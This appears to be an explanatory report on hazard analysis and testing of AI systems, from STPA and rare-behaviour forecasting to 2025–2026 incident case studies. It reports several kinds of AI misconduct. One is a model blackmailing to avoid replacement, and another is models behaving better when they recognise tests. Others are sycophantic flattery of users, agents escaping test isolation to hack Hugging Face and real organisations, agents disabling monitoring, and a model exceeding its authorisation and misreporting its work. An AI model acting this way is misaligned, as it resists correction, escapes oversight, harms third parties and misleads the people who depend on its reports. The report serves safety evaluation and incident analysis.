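*From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (Rismani et al., 2023) reports interviews with 30 practitioners about FMEA and STPA. Many thought the methods could usefully structure their risk assessments, but saw problems fitting them into a fast-moving industry. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) reports similar complaints from 11 interviews, including time pressure and a lack of suitable tools. These interviews help explain why a company might skip a hazard review, but not which hazards it would miss as a result.

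Koessler and Schuett selected techniques for AI developers but left out those meant to help people perform routine tasks reliably, which is the main purpose of a cockpit checklist. They included checklists only as a way for staff to judge the risk of routine decisions, and said the omitted techniques might matter more in future. An engineer who has to confirm a backup before switching on an AI agent already has such a task.

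### What STPA has found in AI systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems: a program that warns doctors of a dangerous infection in premature babies, an automatic insulin system, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. For each system, they drew three control diagrams covering how people develop and use it.

The infection program is supposed to raise the alarm before a doctor suspects anything. In one unsafe action from the hazard analysis, the people preparing the data choose measurements that already reflect a doctor's suspicion, such as whether someone ordered a blood test. The program could then do very well on old records by learning that doctors order blood tests for sick babies, but be of little use for a baby nobody is worried about. A standard accuracy test on those records wouldn't reveal the problem.

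For the image generators, Rismani and colleagues found that the people who build a model often have no way to send feedback to those who collected the data. The employee who sets safety requirements may also have no time to review the data before launch. The researchers say the usual tools miss such hazards because those tools examine the data and the model separately.

The researchers checked their results against published work and with experts on the systems, but didn't compare them with another team's list or with later failures. Experienced developers already know to look for data that give away the answer, so they might have found some of these hazards without the analysis.

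Mylius (2025) noted in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI systems described workshops, expert discussions and forecasts in their safety policies, but no systematic method for finding hazards. He then applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company while other models and people monitor it.

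The analysis revealed causes of harm that were not explicit in the sketch. Some were technical, such as a safeguard that fails without anyone noticing. Others were organisational, such as staff who see a problem but lack the authority to stop work on an urgent project. One scenario was a compound failure that required both a human weakness and a technical one.

However, the sketch wasn't meant to be exhaustive, so almost any careful review would probably have added something. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. He examined only a few unsafe actions, and the system existed only on paper, so he had no real failures to compare with his results. He recommends that AI companies run a pilot on a real system, compare the results with the hazards they already know about, and record the cost.

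He also cites a pilot at Google that used STPA to study the reliability of its services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that, if known earlier, would probably have let Google avoid at least four major incidents. The pilot offers a useful comparison with real failures, but it studied service reliability rather than the behaviour of an AI model. People also judged in hindsight which incidents the analysis could have prevented, and one of the two people who reported the results had co-written the STPA handbook.

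In an older study, *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel and colleagues (2015) tested their hazards more directly. They applied HAZOP to computer vision, listed more than 900 hazards, and marked where these occurred in two standard collections of test images. Six programs that estimate distance from pairs of images did worse on the marked parts than on average. This is good evidence that the hazards were real, but it doesn't show how many others the list missed.

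### Do methods for hardware suit AI?

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) objects to using FMEA and fault trees to assess AI models. Engineers use these methods mainly for hardware, which tends to fail at random. Pumps wear out, for example, and records of similar pumps show roughly how often. Software failures are systematic. If a program contains a bug, every copy contains it, and the only remedy is to change the design. She argues that measuring how often parts fail won't uncover such design problems.

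She thinks the difficulty is even greater with machine learning, because developers design how a model learns but not what it learns. She recommends methods that examine the whole system, including STPA, and a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Koessler and Schuett also left out methods developed for hardware reliability, and doubted that fault trees alone could reveal much about catastrophic risks from AI.

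The objection is strongest against calculations based on failure rates, but people can use fault trees and FMEA without those calculations. The tree for lost customer records shows why the approval step matters so much, even if nobody can estimate how often the agent makes mistakes. An AI product also contains a lot of ordinary software and hardware. Khlaaf herself says that engineers should apply established safety methods to the software around a model, and mentions a case where an ordinary coding error led to uncontrolled acceleration.

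A systematic fault can also have a measurable failure rate. If an agent always misreads a certain phrase, it fails as often as people use that phrase. The rate may be quite different at another company, which supports her argument for assessing each use separately.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that an AI system can fail in new ways that weren't in anyone's diagram. They write that, for a traditional risk assessor, this is like modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

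They still think assessors should estimate probabilities. In the nuclear industry, engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to identify sequences of events that could damage a reactor and calculate how likely each is. Wisakanto and colleagues have written a workbook that adapts this method for AI. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, trace how each could lead to harm, and record their evidence and assumptions. They then place each risk in broad bands for likelihood and severity, because there isn't enough data for exact figures.

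Writing down assumptions should make disagreements easier to resolve, but even broad bands may imply more agreement than exists. The teams that analysed the ammonia plant gave estimates for one accident that differed by a factor of 14,000. If each band covers a factor of ten, those estimates would be about four bands apart, even though the accident involved an unloading arm, which is much more familiar than advanced AI. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there are also no past cases to check the estimates against.

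### Language models as hazard analysts

Hazard reviews take a lot of expert time, so researchers have tried using language models for some of the work. Mylius thinks STPA suits this because it breaks the analysis into small steps that people can check later.

Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Assist in Hazard Analysis?*, used ChatGPT to suggest causes of hazards in three versions of a simple system and concluded that a model could be useful to a human analyst. Qi and colleagues, in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT for STPA of an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. The results were too unreliable without human help, but ChatGPT could sometimes do better than human experts when the process was carefully designed.

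Today's models are far more capable, so they probably make fewer mistakes, but their additions, inventions and omissions are still likely to cause different problems. A model can add hazards from industries that a small team knows little about. If it invents a safeguard, an engineer who knows the system can delete it. Omissions are harder to spot because a long, tidy table looks complete. For example, a model without access to the billing team's procedures may omit a hazard that depends on what the team means by "closed".

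A second model may not help much if both models learned from similar text, because they may well overlook the same hazards. Mylius cites a 2025 study by Graydon and Lehman, who advise treating the use of language models to write or assess safety arguments as experimental until there is evidence that it works.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Testers can also look for rare behaviour without analysing the design. By the rule of three, a test without failures provides little reassurance about a service that handles millions of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from a small test by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure.

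Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query may get a safe answer on one try and a harmful answer on another. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. They estimate it for every query in a test, then look at how quickly the highest values rise as the number of queries grows.

Suppose the subscription company tries 1,000 requests on its database agent, and none causes a wrongful deletion. It then estimates each request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the request causes a wrongful deletion. The tenth most dangerous request, which marks the top 1%, has a probability of one in a million. The most dangerous, which marks the top 0.1%, has a probability of one in 10,000.

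One in a million is 10⁻⁶ and one in 10,000 is 10⁻⁴, so the exponent's size has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast assumes it will shrink by another third each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

| Number of requests | Chance that the most dangerous one causes a wrongful deletion |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
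| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

In general, if *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches, the assumption is that

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*⁻ᵏ

where *C* and *k* are constants. The researchers estimate them from the ten highest results in the test, not just two as in this example. They take the form of the equation from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that people also use to estimate the size of rare floods.

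The total risk can be high even if each query carries little risk. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

To test their method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the elicitation probability of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. They report that 72% of these forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value, and that 86% did when they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000.

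The average error was larger, equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the results had an average error of a factor of about 250, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

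In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating thousands of answers. But a model can word the same harmful information in many ways. In a smaller and more realistic test, they sampled at least 100 answers to each query and checked whether any contained a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce a harmful answer more than half the time.

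They also gave a model up to 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as telling it to act as a medical assistant, and had it answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 14 points compared with 18, when no instructions in the sample had made the bad answer more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. A model may also behave differently when it can act freely than when it answers multiple-choice questions.

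The method is still much more informative than a count of failures if its assumptions hold. The test queries must resemble those in real use, but attackers adapt and customers find new uses for a model. The ten highest results must also be extreme enough to reveal the pattern, and a few unusual queries can change the forecast considerably. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than a thousandfold increase, while popular models handle billions of queries. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tested only that company's models.

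Testers also have to know which behaviour they are looking for, so they can't use the method to forecast a failure nobody imagined. A forecast based on requests alone would leave out a failing backup or a tired approver, which also affect whether the company loses its records.

Another approach is to search deliberately for bad behaviour, for example by changing a prompt repeatedly until something goes wrong. Anthropic (2026) describes simulations in which its researchers looked for seriously harmful behaviour by AI agents from six developers. Such a search can show that a behaviour is possible, but as Jones and colleagues point out, the behaviour may be too rare to occur in practice. A search can also miss common failures if it tests the wrong situations.

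### Failures that develop over a conversation

Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real use. In one of its examples, which Kumari describes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question can seem harmless, but the whole conversation may reveal that the user wants to target vulnerable people. A test that judges one reply at a time would probably miss this compound failure.

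Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to what the tested model says. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point in the conversation.

Cisco compared single-prompt attacks with attacks over several turns on 15 models from five developers. Single-prompt attacks succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, depending on the model, and multi-turn attacks between 8% and 88%. The models also ranked differently in the two tests, so a buyer who chose the safest model on single prompts might not get the safest one in conversation. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, the study used about 30,000 single prompts and more than 1,400 conversations. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in the result.

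Part of the difference could come from giving the attacker more tries. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%. To show that conversation itself weakens a model, researchers need to separate its effect from the effect of repeated attempts.

Two 2026 studies come closer to doing this. *CompanionSafe* compares 1,300 simulated dialogues with AI companions at each of four lengths, from one turn to seven. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* measures the safety of a model's replies separately from how hard the user pushes. The replies became less safe over long conversations, apparently not because the user pushed harder. According to the same paper, the EU's AI Act and its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models include evaluations but don't explicitly address the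 limits of single-turn tests.

Even multi-turn tests may be too short to find some failures. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 60 single-turn and 40 multi-turn conversations for each type of harm, but the multi-turn ones average only three turns. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), most pilot conversations took about 15 turns to settle into a stable pattern, so the researchers used 20. The right length probably depends on the harm, but a three-turn test cannot find a failure that first appears at turn ten.

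Longer conversations also raise the problem of combinations again. If a user can take the conversation in five directions at each turn, there are 78,125 routes through seven turns. A simulated user can follow only some of them, and may favour the more obvious ones.

The Beam, CompanionSafe and vulnerable-user tests all use a language model for at least part of the work of judging conversations. According to Kumari, Anthropic warns that AI judges may overlook harmful information or favour longer answers or models from the same company. A judge might pass a reply that contains harmful information because it also includes a safety warning. If the judge misses half the failures, the measured failure rate will be half the true one, however realistic the conversations are.

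### When a model recognises the test

Models can sometimes tell that they are in a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that, given one test and one real example, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92.

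This matters for safety only if models behave differently when they recognise a test, and there is some evidence that they do. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) gave Claude Opus 4 a fictional situation in which it could use blackmail to avoid being replaced, and told it to consider whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. These conclusions may not have caused the behaviour, since a model already heading towards blackmail might also be more likely to describe the situation as real.

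Anthropic's 2025 safety report on a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, provides more direct evidence. In about 13% of the transcripts from one automated set of tests, the model's output included a statement that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed patterns in its internal activity linked to recognising tests, harmful behaviour increased in some cases. The suppression may have had other effects, but they can't easily explain the whole increase.

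These figures are for models from 2025, and newer ones may be better at recognising tests. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions probably underestimates how often models recognise tests.

A clean test record is less informative if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests but recognises 80% of them and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 2,000 show how it behaves when it believes the situation is real. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its failure rate in real use is 3/2,000, five times the bound of 3/10,000 that would apply if it recognised none of the tests. If it recognises every test, the results put no upper bound on the failure rate. Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues have the same problem, because they assume that a query is as likely to cause a failure in a test as in real use.

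The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the British government's AI Security Institute describes its simulations of how models might behave when they help with safety research inside an AI company. But realistic tests take more work to build, and making them convincing may become harder as models improve.

Developers can also use experience with earlier models as evidence. In its risk assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic cites the model's continuity with past ones as evidence against deception that could undermine the tests. This is reasonable if people have used the earlier models widely and would have noticed serious deception. It is less convincing when a new model is much more capable than the last, because the new model might be the first that can deceive its testers.

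## AI incidents and what the reviews before them did

OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of several failures in 2025 and 2026 that their checks did not prevent. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model because of its test results.

The table compares five cases. In the last column, "not checked" means nobody looked for the fault, and "checked and missed" means people ran relevant tests and didn't find it. "Seen and overruled" means someone noticed a sign of the problem but the work went ahead. "Caught" means the check stopped it.

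| Case | Existing check and what it asked | Conditions that combined | Signal beforehand | What changed afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Tests, expert trials and a small user trial: is the model capable, safe and popular? | Several training changes that each looked good | Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI said it would block launches over bad behaviour | Seen and overruled |
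| Claude bugs, August–September 2025 | Benchmarks, spot checks and small first rollouts: does the model still work well? | A routing bug and a change in server load; a hidden software fault and the removal of a workaround | User complaints from early August | Anthropic developed more sensitive tests and promised to run them on the live service | Checked and missed |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | An isolated test environment and security alerts: is there suspicious activity? | Impossible tasks, persistent agents, messages between agents, unknown software flaws | Sightings in May, an alert in June, a compromised service in early July | OpenAI tightened isolation, monitoring and its rules for stopping a run | Seen and overruled |
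| Claude security tests, from April 2026 | Security exercises: can the model find a hidden piece of information? | Live internet access, instructions that denied it, no limits on where to search | Doubts in the models' written reasoning | Anthropic expanded monitoring and checks on suppliers | Not checked |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Tests before release: does the model stay within its instructions and report its work accurately? | More persistence and too little respect for limits | The test results | OpenAI shelved the October release | Caught |

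### A more agreeable ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of its model GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. It was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by 27 April, and the company began restoring the old version the next day.

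The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a training reward for the kinds of answers that users mark with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If so, the failure was compound but not rare, since it was obvious within days.

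OpenAI tested the changes together before launch. Its usual process is to test many small adjustments separately, combine them into one model and evaluate that model. But none of the evaluations used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. A covering array would have had the same weakness, because it lists which combinations to test but not what to measure.

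The user trial probably had a further weakness. OpenAI gave the new model to a few people and measured things such as their thumbs-up ratings and how much they used it. If training has made a model too agreeable, a trial that measures approval is likely to make the model look better. The training and the trial could therefore go wrong for the same reason, which would make this partly a common-cause failure.

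Only the expert testers noticed a sign of the problem. Some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the good test results and the users' reactions, and launched the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

That is easier to see afterwards. OpenAI had already made several major updates to GPT-4o, and it doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about those.

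### Bugs that the benchmarks missed

In early August 2025, some users began complaining that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. The complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual ones until late August, when their number and persistence led Anthropic to investigate. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run the models.

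The first bug sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they shared work among servers. The change would have been harmless without the bug, but two days later, in the worst hour, the bug affected 16% of requests.

Another bug had been hidden since at least December 2024. Engineers had noticed that the software sometimes discarded the most likely next word, and added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a different fault, which appeared only with certain models and workloads. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that new safeguards can introduce hazards, and this case suggests that engineers should review the removal of old safeguards just as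 carefully.

The remaining bug came from a single configuration error, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Two of the three bugs were each compound failures, but the three didn't combine into a single compound failure. Their overlap mainly made them all harder to diagnose, because different users had different problems at different times.

Anthropic's checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers, and releases to small groups first. A benchmark could miss the first bug, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly, but only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall score falls from 80% to 79.84%. In a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by more than a percentage point. If 16% of requests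 go to the wrong server, the score falls to 76.8%. Engineers might have noticed that drop, but only if they had sent the test questions through the live service.

Claude also often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it could still reach the right final answer despite the bugs. Anthropic's privacy rules restricted engineers' access to users' conversations. Those rules are justified, but they made the bugs harder to reproduce.

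Bad answers were also more common for some users than the average suggests, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up questions usually went there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

This bug was hard to find by measuring the quality of answers. If engineers had counted the short requests reaching servers meant for long ones, they would probably have found it in the first week, regardless of how it affected the answers.

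### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, to decide what protections they needed before release. It had turned off many of the safeguards in its public products to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on an isolated environment to prevent harm. Agents in the test got around the isolation. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently while looking for ways to pass the test.

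In its technical report, OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The agents kept working for a very long time on some tasks that were impossible, and messages from other agents led them away from their original goal. They also exploited previously unknown software flaws.

These conditions were not independent, though. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. Agents that were stuck kept trying, which made them more likely to seek help. The combination was therefore less of a coincidence than OpenAI's description suggests.

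OpenAI had also had several warnings.

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, as well as cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents in this type of test and noticed the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
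- **5 July:** Responders found that an internal service had been compromised at administrator level. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt it.
- **7 July:** The security tests resumed. Agents reached the internet again the next day.
- **19 July:** Another alert led to a wider investigation. By the next day, OpenAI had connected its agents to a break-in that Hugging Face had made public on 16 July.

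The 27 June alert is the clearest reason to classify this case as "seen and overruled", though "overruled" may be a little unfair to the people involved, because the information was scattered. The leaders responsible for the 5 July response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. Boeing had a similar problem when it analysed a faulty sensor and a moving stabiliser separately.

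The response on 5 July also seems to have focused on how the agents had gained access, which was necessary but didn't address why they kept trying. If agents have found several ways around a barrier, fixing the known gaps gives only weak assurance that they won't find another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI later found its training had sometimes rewarded related forms of cheating.

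The warnings may look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many alerts its on-call staff received that month, or how many they were right to dismiss. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period begins after all the warnings in May, June and early July, so outsiders depend mainly on OpenAI's own account of how staff handled them.

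### Would monitoring have prevented it?

OpenAI already had AI monitors that read an agent's written reasoning and flag dangerous behaviour. It used them on many training runs but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitoring methods after studying this incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how well they would detect a different kind of failure. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable".

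The staff who received an alert on 27 June let the run continue. After the breach, OpenAI changed its rules so that, for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The new safeguards were soon tested when an agent that was supposed to be training offline reached a public chatbot on 20 September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused other training, tests and tool use involving its most capable models.

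The isolation failed again in September, but the response was much better than in July, when 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. Detection had improved since July, but the June alert had come just a day after agents compromised the internal service. The important difference in September was that people stopped the run. They still took far longer than 30 minutes to do so, although they may not have put the alert in the most severe category.

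One successful alert can't tell us the monitor's detection rate. If it had missed four similar incidents, OpenAI might not know about them yet.

### Tests that were online by mistake

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, and nobody at Anthropic noticed until late July. The two organisations Anthropic had been able to contact had not noticed either.

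All six runs used test environments from Irregular, an outside company that helps Anthropic evaluate its models. The instructions told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The instructions also didn't limit where the model could search. In one exercise, the invented target company happened to share its name with a real website, and four of the six runs led to an attack on the real company.

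The false instruction weakened another safeguard, the model's own caution. In most of the runs, the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. They sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the systems might be real, but nobody was reading it at the time. Claude Opus 4.7 continued even after concluding that its target was real, whereas an unreleased research model stopped. Anthropic rightly says that three incidents without experimental controls aren't enough to show that newer models behave better.

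Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding even one of the six. But this rare failure required test machines to have internet access, which someone could easily have checked before the first run by trying to open a website from one of them, or from several if only some were connected.

Anthropic acknowledges that checking the internet connections beforehand or monitoring the tests as they ran could have revealed the problem. The tests measured the models' capabilities, and both companies assumed the tests were isolated, so "not checked" seems the right description.

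### Did a shared supplier cause several incidents?

The same mistaken belief about the internet connection caused all three of Anthropic's incidents, though they involved different exercises and models. Running more exercises in the same environments wouldn't have provided independent assurance.

The evidence for a common cause across several AI developers is much weaker. Axios reports that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing, but Axios doesn't link those incidents to Irregular. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described other incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute as separate from the Hugging Face breach.

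Even if several developers used Irregular, their incidents would have a common cause only if the same mistake led to each of them. Investigators could check this by comparing the network settings and instructions that each developer used.

An incident at the AI Security Institute shows that correcting the internet connection in Irregular's environments wouldn't have solved the whole problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a security test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Mythos 5 had also caused one of the incidents at Irregular, where people had misunderstood the connection.

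There is better evidence for a different shared factor, which is that OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute all ran their tests without some of the safeguards that protect the public. This lets them measure a model's full abilities, but it removes several layers of protection while developers are still finding out how dangerous the model is.

Those layers may matter a great deal. In tests after the July breach, OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce its tendency to compromise its surroundings more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says its public safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. These are the companies' own estimates, made after the event, but they suggest that isolation was the main protection during the incidents.

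### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the release in September because of problems in internal tests. The model sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking or gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also attempted to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

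The model had also become better at persisting when a task became difficult, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Persistence is useful in a model that respects its limits. A model that ignores them may do little damage if it soon gives up, but it is more worrying if it persists, as the Hugging Face breach had shown. If it also misreports its work, the user is less likely to notice.

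OpenAI's review therefore caught a dangerous combination, but probably not a rare failure. The problems appeared in ordinary internal tests, and the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, which suggests that OpenAI could measure these tendencies fairly easily. The testers also had a recent disaster to guide them, like the Spanair crew in Palma who tested their takeoff alarm because they remembered the crash in Madrid. They used that experience well, but we can't tell from this case whether the same review would catch an unfamiliar failure.

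OpenAI's decision to give up a planned launch of a flagship product answers the criticism that no result of a release review would ever change the plan. But a dangerous ability alone had not led OpenAI to hold back the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. The company had released it less than a month earlier, even though it was OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company strengthened its protections for that release.

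We can't tell whether it drew the line in the right place. GPT-6.1 Astra was never released to the public, so nobody knows what harm it would have done. Mint reports that the AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The institute's tests were different from OpenAI's, so the results don't show which Astra model was more dangerous.

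A review before public release would also have come too late for the Hugging Face breach. The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

### California's allegations

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified. No court has tested the allegations, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes.

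Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), while OpenAI describes a rare and unexpected combination. Both have an interest in their own description, and each may be partly right. Few people could have predicted in April exactly how the agents would reach Hugging Face. By 5 July, though, OpenAI had good reason to expect that agents in these tests would try to get around the controls again, and the best public evidence for this comes from its own report.

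OpenAI expanded its monitoring after July. According to Associated Press, Bonta alleged that OpenAI had reported finding that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If agents can do this, the absence of alerts is poor evidence that nothing is wrong, just as the silent alarm in Madrid was poor evidence that the flaps were set.

AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta also called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number is alarming, but the failure rate depends on how many comparable runs OpenAI carried out. Eighty incidents would be one in 100 over 8,000 runs, but one in 100,000 over 8 million. The seriousness of the incidents also matters, as does how many of them OpenAI's staff stopped before they did any harm.

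### Why there is no detection rate

Reviews caught the failure in one of the table's five cases, but this doesn't mean that reviews of AI systems catch 20% of failures. The five cases became public partly because they were serious or unusual. Developers seldom publish reports on faults they find and fix quickly.

The public reports would be the same whether OpenAI and Anthropic quietly caught 36 more comparable problems during this period or none. Their reviews would have caught 37 of 41 problems, or 90%, in the first case and one of five, or 20%, in the second.

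The cases also come from two companies, which wrote most of the accounts themselves, and some could fit more than one category. The GPT-4o update, for instance, could be classed as "not checked" because it wasn't tested for sycophancy, or as "seen and overruled" because testers were uneasy about it.

Even a full list of the failures that reviews caught without publicity wouldn't be enough to calculate a detection rate, because the total must also include failures nobody has noticed. Anthropic's three incidents went unnoticed until July 2026, and Anthropic found them only because OpenAI's disclosure led it to look.

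## Designing the review before training, internal use and release

A review just before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI now reviews its models much earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines from 28 September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

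### OpenAI's reviews at three stages

Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for advanced AI as "nascent".

Some of the guidelines address weaknesses that the 2026 incidents exposed. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the technical guidelines. Under these guidelines, developers should have partly trained models attack their own sandbox (an isolated test environment) and every service they could reach from it. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, track how often models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further progress.

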